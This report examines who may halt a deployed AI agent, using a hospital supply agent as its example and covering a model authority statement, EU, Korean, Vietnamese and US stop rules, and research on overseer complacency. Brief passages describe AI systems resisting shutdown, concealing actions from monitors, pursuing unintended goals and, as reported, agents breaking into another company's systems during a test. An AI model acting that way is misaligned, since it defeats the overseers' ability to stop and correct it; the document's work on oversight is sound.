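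Different firms also control different parts of an agent. A ship's master commands everyone aboard, and when several offshore facilities work together, the operator must name one person with ultimate work authority over all of them. Nobody has such authority over a typical agent. The hospital's buyer cannot give orders to the model's developer or to the company that runs the servers, so saying that she may "shut down the AI" would overstate her power. The hospital can give her authority over its own accounts, connections and machines, but her power over the vendor has to come from the contract or from the laws that the next section discusses.

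Finally, masters and pilots earn their authority through years of training, and they share the danger with their passengers. A buyer who has just become an overseer has neither the training nor the same personal reason to act. Written authority will not make up for that, but without it even a skilled overseer may wait for permission.

### A model authority statement

The statement below is for the hospital's supply agent. Its roles, quantities and time limits are invented, and each deployer should choose its own. For a delivery robot, the first row of the table should let anyone press the stop button.

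**Authority to halt the supply agent**

1. The senior buyer on duty is the overseer. If she is unavailable, the stores manager takes over, and after him the night site manager. The duty board shows who holds the role, and the outgoing overseer records each handover.

2. The overseer should halt the agent if:
   - it acts outside its task or continues after a correction;
   - it places an order for more than twice the usual quantity and she knows of no reason;
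   - its account differs from the supplier's records;
   - three similar small errors appear within a week; or
   - she cannot tell what it is doing.

   She does not need to prove a fault or find its cause.

3. Each person has these powers:

| Person | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Any member of staff | Ask the overseer to halt the agent and receive an answer within 10 minutes | Change the agent's accounts |
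| Overseer | Correct, override or halt the agent; suspend any hospital account it uses; start the manual fallback | Restart the agent, except under clause 7 |
| Director of operations | Restart the agent under clause 7 | Delay or cancel a halt |
| Vendor | Halt the agent, telling the overseer at once | Restart the agent or restore its access |

4. The overseer needs no approval from her manager, the vendor or anyone else. If anyone obstructs her, she may phone the chief executive directly. If she refuses a request to halt, she records her reasons.

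5. The hospital will not punish anyone for an honest halt or request, even if the agent was working properly. It will not hold the overseer responsible for harm that she had no means of noticing or preventing. The hospital pays for each halt from central funds, not the purchasing budget.

6. The overseer tells the vendor within 30 minutes after a halt what she saw and which accounts she suspended. The agent stays off if the vendor does not reply.

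7. The director may restart the agent when a buyer has checked all unfinished and manual orders, and someone has either corrected the fault and tested the correction or removed the agent's power to repeat the harm. The director first records the reasons in writing. If the cause is still unknown, the agent may only propose orders for a buyer to approve. If the overseer finds a harmless explanation during the same shift, she may restart the agent herself and record what she found.

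8. The chief executive signs this statement, and the hospital reviews it after every halt and at least once a year.

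## What laws and proposals say about local control

The hospital's authority statement binds only its own staff. It can't require a vendor to supply an agent that the buyer can stop, and it doesn't help a hospital that hasn't written one. Legislators could address both problems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest, but its rules on stop buttons and overseers won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and probably don't cover the agent that orders the gloves.

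### The EU AI Act's division of labour

The Act calls the vendor a "provider" and applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the vendor to design such a system so that its overseers can override its output or "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", which must bring it to a halt "in a safe state". As Perez explains, the vendor must also describe its oversight measures in the instructions for use, so a deployer should know how to stop the system before switching it on.

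Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes close to requiring an on-site overseer, but the article does not require these people to be present where the system's actions take effect. Article 14 also does not specify that the stop button must work when the vendor's servers are down.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system, following the vendor's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, the public body that polices unsafe products.

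Suppose the hospital uses an agent to sift applications for nursing jobs, and a recruiter notices that it rejects everyone who trained abroad. Under Article 14, the vendor should have given her a way to stop it, and under Article 26(2), the hospital should have trained and authorised her to do so. Article 26(5) then requires the hospital to suspend the agent and report the problem without undue delay. This duty does not depend on the vendor's agreement, so the vendor's assurance that the agent is working properly would not by itself justify leaving it on.

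If the hospital has identified a serious incident, in which the harm has already happened, it must instead tell the vendor first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Perez would have deployers tell the vendor and the authority at the same time, which seems sensible because the vendor has a commercial interest in how the authority first hears of the problem.

The hospital's duty to suspend covers only its own use. The same agent may keep rejecting foreign-trained nurses at other hospitals until the vendor corrects it or the authority intervenes. If the authority finds that the agent presents a risk, it can give the vendor up to 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the agent. If the vendor fails to act, the authority can impose restrictions itself.

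A deployer can also take on the vendor's duties, sometimes without realising it. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), this happens when an organisation puts its own brand on another firm's high-risk system or creates an agent for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that sets up its own recruitment agent on a general office platform may therefore be responsible for building the mechanism that halts the agent, as well as for using it.

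If the hospital rebrands or substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system, the original vendor must still give it information and "reasonably expected technical access". But Perez points out that the Act requires this help for showing that the system meets the legal requirements, not for stopping it. The duty to provide a way to stop the system can therefore pass from a firm that runs the software to one that only rents it. Before putting its name on an agent, a hospital should test whether it can halt the agent without the vendor's help.

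### Which agents the Act covers, and when

The Act does not define "agent". It regulates AI systems according to their purpose, so two agents running the same software may have different legal status. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but one that checks invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also does something like judge creditworthiness. The supply agent resembles the invoice agent, so Articles 14 and 26 probably do not cover it. The hospital could still adopt the same division of work voluntarily.

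Having a person approve an agent's decisions does not take the agent out of the high-risk category. According to the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by Data Protection Report, human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. A recruitment agent would remain high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection.

An amendment passed in 2026 puts the delivery robot under different rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a page on an unofficial website about the AI Act, explains that machinery is no longer under the Act's full high-risk regime. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but Article 26 is not listed. If the robot's AI counts as high-risk, its manufacturer will have to provide a means of stopping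 it, but the hospital's duty to assign a trained and authorised person may not carry over.

The recitals, or explanatory notes, to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limit "safety components" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They exclude systems meant only for purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency. Software that detects a patient in a robot's path would probably qualify, but software that only picks the quickest corridor would not. The vendor's stated purpose determines whether software qualifies, so a deployer should read that statement before relying on the law to guarantee that the robot can be stopped.

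The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the final regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the day it entered into force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment; and
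- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 14 is in Section 2 and Article 26 is in Section 3, so both are delayed. A hospital buying a recruitment agent in December 2026 cannot yet rely on either article, although the agent may still be in use when they take effect.

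Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Vendors that follow an official standard can presume they meet the legal requirement it covers, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. One of those is supposed to turn Article 14's general language about human oversight into requirements engineers can test. Until it is published, vendors have little official guidance on what counts as an adequate way to stop an agent that works through a dozen accounts.

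One duty does apply to deployers of ordinary systems like the supply agent. The Act originally required them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. The amendment weakened this duty, so that deployers need only take measures to support AI literacy. A deployer could comply by giving staff a general course on chatbots, without ever showing the buyer how to suspend the agent's login.

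### What the rules leave open

Perez argues that European rules cover parts of stopping an AI system but do not fully explain how to do it. The overseer, the deployer, the vendor and the market surveillance authority can interrupt or restrict a high-risk system. The EU AI Act sets out whom they must inform, but it does not coordinate their actions or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

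He also objects that no public authority may use the stop required by Article 14. An authority can force a product off the market or disable its use through a recall, but it can't order the recruiter to press the button. This arrangement is reasonable for most faults, because the recruiter can see what the agent is doing and act within minutes, while an official may not know the agent exists. The gap matters more when the hospital refuses to stop an agent that is harming people, because the authority must then use a slower procedure.

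Getting the evidence to justify a stop is a bigger problem for the person on site. Article 26(5) requires a stop when the deployer has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk, but gives the deployer no independent way to find out. The deployer monitors the system against instructions the vendor wrote and can't inspect the model. Perez contrasts this with airlines, which don't build aircraft but keep their own engineers and flight data. An airline can use these to challenge a manufacturer's explanation, while a hospital that sees only the agent's output may have little evidence for questioning the vendor's reassurance.

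Perez suggests giving deployers access to the vendor's records of how it tested the system. He would also require the authority to evaluate credible evidence from a deployer and give a reasoned decision within a set time. These changes would help the recruiter after she has noticed a pattern, but they would not establish how many doubtful rejections justify a halt, so the hospital still needs written triggers like those in its authority statement.

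The Act does not define a "safe state" either. Suppose the recruiter stops the agent after it has rejected 60 of 200 applicants. Those 60 people believe they have lost their chance of a job, and the other 140 are still waiting. If the system sends emails from a separate queue, more rejections may go out after the halt. Whether the result is safe depends on which parts stopped and what happens to the unfinished work. The hospital knows its own hiring deadlines, so it is probably better placed than a legislator to define the safe state. But the vendor has to explain which queues keep running.

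The law also leaves coordination among vendors to private agreement. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Perez notes that the article does not cover their duties to one another during a stop. If one firm supplies the recruitment agent and another runs its model, the hospital cannot assume that calling the supplier will also alert the firm running the model.

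For agents that control physical equipment, Perez proposes requiring the equipment's supplier to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or technical knowledge. This would suit the delivery robot, because someone trapped behind it has no time to look for the overseer. It would do little for the recruitment agent, whose harm is hard to see and has no physical location. Perez also wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when an AI system stops. Without a manual fallback, even an overseer with full legal power to stop the system will be reluctant to do so.

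### How rare binding stop rules are

Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He counted a stop requirement as binding if it gave someone the power to order an interruption, or required someone to carry one out or make one possible. Seven documents contained a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, a Vietnamese law and a California law.

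The total makes binding rules look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty entries are American state statutes on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem and contain no stop requirement. Counting them as one entry would give seven out of 28, or a quarter. The list also includes voluntary policies and international principles, which are not expected to bind deployers. Perez left out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as driving, so a deployer also has to check the rules of its own sector. For a utility in Montana, these include the state's 2025 Right to Compute Act, which has a provision on AI that controls critical infrastructure.

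Of the seven rules, only the EU Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The Chinese measures mainly control content and services. The Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, concerns a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If a customer removes that ability, the vendor must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out. A hospital could lose access to a system under that rule, but the rule would not help it stop a faulty one.

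Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization grants the most direct emergency power. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" when people are in imminent danger of death or injury, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. A hospital that uses an AI agent could receive such a request. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so the hospital might have no means of carrying out the shutdown.

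A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign people to manage and oversee it. The minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation, so the power is unsuitable for an emergency. A separate Korean act provides for shutdown, but neither act requires the vendor to give the overseer a shutdown control.

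Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Government agencies can also require a suspension when necessary. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help put it right. Perez considers this the most complete national assignment of stopping duties in his survey. Europe's arrangement is better for someone at the point of use, however, because it requires the deployer to suspend the system. Vietnam's incident rule requires a deployer such as a hospital to report and assist, but doesn't expressly authorize it to halt the system.

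Systems that were already running in Vietnam have an extra 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, so an existing hospital system has until September 2027. The government can still suspend the system during that period if it decides the system poses a risk of serious harm.

### The AI Kill Switch Act in the United States

No American law specific to AI gives an official the power to stop a running AI system. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give an official that power. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

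The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, applies to systems that would take more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That would include the largest model developers and possibly a large vendor that builds agents on another company's model. A hospital that only uses an agent would not be covered.

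Covered companies would have to be able to do four things: stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
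- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system concealing its abilities or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism; and
- loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Once the department decided that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, from slowing the system to shutting it down. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

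The supply agent's 40 cartons of gloves would fall far below the damage threshold, but the bill sets no minimum harm for interference with a shutdown or loss of control. If a covered model kept the agent running by disabling the hospital's shutdown command, that might count as an incident even if no patient suffered. The company behind the model would have to report it, but might learn of it only from the hospital's overseer. The bill gives her no control of her own and no right to ask the department for an order.

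An order under the bill could also switch off an agent that the hospital depends on. The company would have to notify users of the order "to the extent practicable", but the bill does not guarantee any advance warning. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and the department would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time, so the hospital could be without the model for a week even if the appeal succeeded. The bill asks the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move users to a backup or an earlier version, but a hospital should still plan on having neither.

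Perez notes that the order would come after an incident, and that the bill sets no time limit or conditions for restarting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points to another gap. The bill excludes structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would therefore not clearly cover the case that drew attention to it, even if one argues that agents loose on the open internet were no longer in a test.

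In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. His election to the Democratic leadership may help its chances later.

A competing federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective. As Broadband Breakfast describes them, neither version appears aimed at state rules about who may halt an agent inside a hospital, but the final wording could change that.

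### What American states require

State legislators have so far focused on reporting, disclosure and the review of individual decisions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez observes that neither act ensures that the authority can do anything to stop the model.

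California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model and every version under their control. They would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure and describe in advance when they would carry one out. The bill did not cover the accounts and machines through which a deployed agent acts, so a hospital using an agent would still have needed its own ways to stop it.

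A more recent California proposal, the PAUSE Act, would have made a companion chatbot stop replying after a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. It could have resumed only after a person had reviewed the exchange. This design is useful beyond chatbots because the halt is automatic but a person decides whether to restart the system. However, the reviewer would have worked for the operator, and the legislature did not enact the bill.

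Other states protect the power to override individual decisions, which leaves the system running. From January 2027, a person in Colorado who suffers an adverse outcome from certain automated decisions may ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a recruitment agent rejects a nurse, a review could help that nurse, but the agent would go on rejecting other applicants. Employers could also argue that reviews cost too much to be commercially reasonable.

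Texas has a stricter rule for medical insurance. Firms that review whether a patient's treatment is necessary may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, so a person has to decide every refusal instead of catching the software's mistakes afterwards. The rule does not give a nurse or doctor a right to override an agent that their own hospital uses.

American deployers can find better guidance in the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It calls for organizations to have working mechanisms to override or deactivate an AI system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and to assign responsibility for using them. The framework is voluntary, but a hospital can adopt it as policy and ask vendors to show how their products meet it.

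### Rules for outsiders who have to move a vehicle

Most AI laws don't address what power someone should have over a system that belongs to another organisation. Driverless vehicles raise this question. In San Francisco, Austin and Dallas, cars owned by other organisations blocked police officers and firefighters. Article 26 of the EU AI Act would not recognise these responders as overseers, because it makes the deployer responsible for choosing who oversees the system.

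Texas has begun to regulate how robotaxi companies prepare for encounters with emergency responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new rules will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Texas law also directs the responsible state department to restrict or withdraw a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe operating condition. The state can use these powers to press a company whose cars repeatedly block ambulances, but suspending a licence after an incident does not help responders clear the street during it.

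A response plan's value depends on whether it lets the crew move the vehicle without first calling the company, even if the vehicle has no steering wheel.

Germany's technical supervisor and the response-time guidelines in California's SB 1246 could shorten the wait for help, but a firefighter whose call goes unanswered would still need her own control and the authority to use it.

### Who may stop what

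The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who may or must stop | What they can stop | Position of the person on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment; August 2028 for regulated products | The overseer may interrupt; the deployer must suspend if it sees a risk | The deployer's own use of a high-risk system | Strong if the deployer assigns someone there |
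| EU AI Act, market powers | Largely in force; Articles 14 and 26 apply later | National authorities, or the Commission for general-purpose models | The product's or model's availability | None, but a deployer's report may prompt action |
| EU machinery regulation | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | The manufacturer must provide the means to stop | The machine | No Article 26 duty on the list to be carried over |
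| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Any central agency head may request a shutdown | A running AI system | The user may have to carry out the request |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force, with extra time for existing systems | Developers and providers; government agencies | A running system and its availability | Must record, report and assist |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In committee | The Department of Homeland Security orders; the company carries it out | Very large AI systems, after a covered incident | May receive a notice |
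| California AI Transparency Act | In force | The vendor must revoke a licence | A customer's use after it removes the labelling ability | None |
| Colorado law on automated decisions | From January 2027 | A reviewer may change a decision | One decision, not the system | An affected person may request the review |
| Texas vehicle law | Authorisation power in law; further rules announced in 2026 | The responsible state department | A vehicle's authorisation to operate | Depends on the company's response plan |
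| Germany, Road Traffic Act | In force | The technical supervisor | Automated driving in a vehicle | The supervisor may be remote |

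## Keeping the overseer able and willing to act

A hospital may give its buyer all the authority and controls she needs to halt the supply agent, and two years later she may still let a bad order through. She may have become worse at judging orders, or check them less closely because the agent is usually right. She may also notice the fault but put off acting on it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) summarise her argument that automating the routine part of a job turns the worker into a supervisor and takes away the experience needed to step in when the automation fails.

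### How skill fades

The best-known measurement of this effect in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They then did some examinations with the tool and some without it, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after.

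Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients also differed, although one difference makes the result more convincing. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning,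 found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

A later Norwegian trial did not find this effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar tool. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using the tool and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The less experienced group had gained about 17 months of practice in between, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase.

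Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore be real but temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter for an overseer, because she works beside the agent until the moment she has to take over. She may also lose more skill than the doctors did, because they still examined every patient themselves, while a buyer whose agent places all the orders gets no practice.

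### How attention and doubt fade

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog essay, recounts experiments from the late 1940s in which Norman Mackworth asked people to watch for rare signals. The participants detected far fewer after the first half hour. The essay also describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which some participants had an automated aid that occasionally failed to raise an alert. These participants missed 41 percent of the problems, compared with 3 percent for those without the aid, apparently because they took the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

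Anthropic tested the same weakness in people using Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked permission before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 percent.

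Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a buyer spending her hospital's money might take more care than they did. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers did worse as sessions went on, because the stakes stayed the same.

A slower decline may happen over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who regularly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues think habit is the likeliest explanation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code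 improved, which would also explain the drop in comments.

Asking the overseer whether she is coping is not enough, because people can be confident in their work even when they have failed to correct an agent's mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The defective code passed the supplied checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

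A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a hospital should not rely on last month's failure to keep its buyer alert.

Many official policies nevertheless rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 documents on human oversight, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. According to the blog essay, he concluded that low-level human approval mainly produces compliance on paper and moves blame to whoever clicked "confirm", even though that person lacks control. His review concerns government algorithms and is older than today's agents,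 but it still applies to a hospital with a policy that "a buyer reviews every order" if the hospital has never counted how many bad orders the buyer catches.

### Why people hesitate to break off

Even a skilled, attentive person with full authority may carry on when the rules require them to stop. If an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, airlines require pilots to abandon the landing and climb away to try again, which is called a go-around. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that only around 3 percent of those end in a go-around. In about one of every 26 approaches, then, pilots continue when they should have gone around.

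Most of these landings end safely, so each one may make the rule seem overcautious. Some of the limits may be too strict. But *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, a NASA paper, cites a study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway. Going around could have prevented 83 percent of them.

The buyer will have a similar experience. Under her authority statement, she must halt the agent if it orders more than twice the usual quantity for no reason she knows of. If the first ten such orders turn out to be harmless, she may let the eleventh through without checking it. The hospital can make this less likely by having the ordering software hold any such order until she releases it. The hospital should also compare how often the agent crosses a limit with how often she acts. If she acts in 3 percent of those cases, either the limit is wrong or she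 has stopped applying it.

Anthropic's February 2026 data on Claude Code are more hopeful. New users let the agent run without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeded 40 percent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Those users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Perhaps they had switched from approving each step to watching for moments when they were needed.

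The figures have simpler explanations too. The product asked for approval by default, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, acknowledges that some users may just have changed the setting to suit themselves. Users who no longer receive approval requests can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if users paid no more attention. The figures also do not show whether the interruptions prevented any harm.

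### How many agents one person can watch

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who often ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. Errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but the developers missed these signals most consistently. Some came back to an agent and found it stuck.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed help and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, participants completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. A manager who looked only at the output might conclude that each person could take on more agents, even though there was no evidence that people had become better at correcting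 them.

No study gives a safe number for purchasing agents or delivery robots. A deployer can estimate one by assuming that all the agents go wrong together, which could happen if they run on the same model:

agents per overseer = (time to harm − time to notice and decide) ÷ time to halt one agent

Suppose harm becomes permanent after 20 minutes, the overseer needs 8 minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do, and each agent takes 4 minutes to halt. She can then oversee (20 − 8) ÷ 4 = 3 agents. A control that halts all of them at once would remove this limit, but she would still have to keep three kinds of work going without the agents. The hospital should set the number of agents per overseer by whichever task is harder, halting the agents or keeping their work going.

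### Can anyone follow a fast, expert agent?

The evidence partly supports the objection that oversight is hopeless because no person can keep up with such a system. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Three such agents would together produce text about twenty times as fast as their overseer could read it.

The overseer may also know less than the agent. *CoworkerBench* (2026) compared people and agents on simulated workdays in an organisation. Agents passed 95 percent of the technical checks on average, and people passed 69 percent. On checks of discretion and fairness, agents and people scored almost the same, at 57 and 56 percent, but the best agent did much better than people on both. The people worked against an artificially fast clock, which probably lowered their scores. Even so, a deployer cannot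 assume that its overseer has better judgement than the agent.

The objection is therefore sound if the overseer's job is to judge every decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three jobs, each harder than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she finds the system's mistakes and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she intervenes only when the system is wrong, so that the two together can do better than either alone. Most overseers of fast agents should aim for the first job and a limited version of the second, noticing when the agent has broken a limit set in advance.

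For the supply agent, such limits might cover the size of an order, the total spent in a day and the list of approved suppliers. Checking them takes no expertise in AI, and software can do it continuously. The buyer has to decide what to do when the software reports a breach. This is a much smaller task than following the agent's reasoning, and she can do it even if the agent has more information about gloves than she does.

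But limits don't catch faults that stay within them. The hidden defects in the programming study passed every supplied check, and participants missed most of them. An order for gloves of the wrong size at the usual price would pass too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, because the agent is meant to handle situations its makers did not foresee. It concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. That may be right for unusual or high-stakes actions, but Anthropic's testers show that a person adds little when she has to approve every step.

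Limits also go out of date. If the supplier starts packing gloves in larger cartons, an order for the usual number of cartons will bring too many gloves. An agent that cannot place one large order may place four small ones, so the hospital also needs a limit on the day's total. As the pilots show, a person may recognise a breach and carry on anyway.

The overseer's best defence against faults inside the limits is to compare the agent's work with something the agent did not produce. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who caught which errors when a person ran experiments with a team of AI agents. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Among the errors missed by whoever made them, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent did. Similarly, the buyer can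 go to the stockroom and see that the gloves are the wrong size without reading any of the agent's output.

### A programme for keeping the overseer capable

The hospital should start by choosing someone who knows the work. In the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result suggests that an experienced buyer would make a better overseer than an AI enthusiast with no purchasing experience.

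She also needs to know this particular agent. A short written brief, kept where she works, could cover the following:

| What she needs to know | Example for the supply agent | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | About 200 orders a day, nearly all before noon, with the usual quantity for each item | The purchasing department, from the supplier's records |
| Permissions | Every account, connection and spending limit, and how to close each one | Whoever administers the hospital's accounts |
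| Known faults | It confuses boxes with cartons when a catalogue changes | The overseers, after each correction or halt |
| Recent updates | The vendor changed the model on Tuesday, so check more orders this week | The vendor tells the hospital, and the hospital tells every overseer |

**Regular work without the agent.** Each week, the buyer might decide what two wards need and place all their orders herself. Approving a list the agent drew up would exercise less of her skill. No study has established how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors kept doing some examinations without AI and still appeared to get worse, so the hospital should track the accuracy of her own orders. Timed exercises can test whether she can take over everything at short notice.

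**A few careful checks.** Participants in the programming study spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Suppose that the agent places 1,000 orders a week and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 50 hours, so the buyer would have to skim. If she checks 60 chosen at random, it takes three hours. When 5 percent of all orders are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them:

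1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent

If she recognises only two in five of the bad orders she looks at, as people did in the programming study, her chance of catching at least one falls to about 70 percent. She would still have a good chance of finding a persistent fault within two weeks. But a single bad order has only a 6 percent chance of being in the sample, so the hospital needs limits and delivery checks to catch costly one-off mistakes.

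She should also find out how she did. Participants in the programming study caught 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain some of that gain. The hospital could occasionally plant a faulty order that cannot reach the supplier, then tell her whether she caught it.

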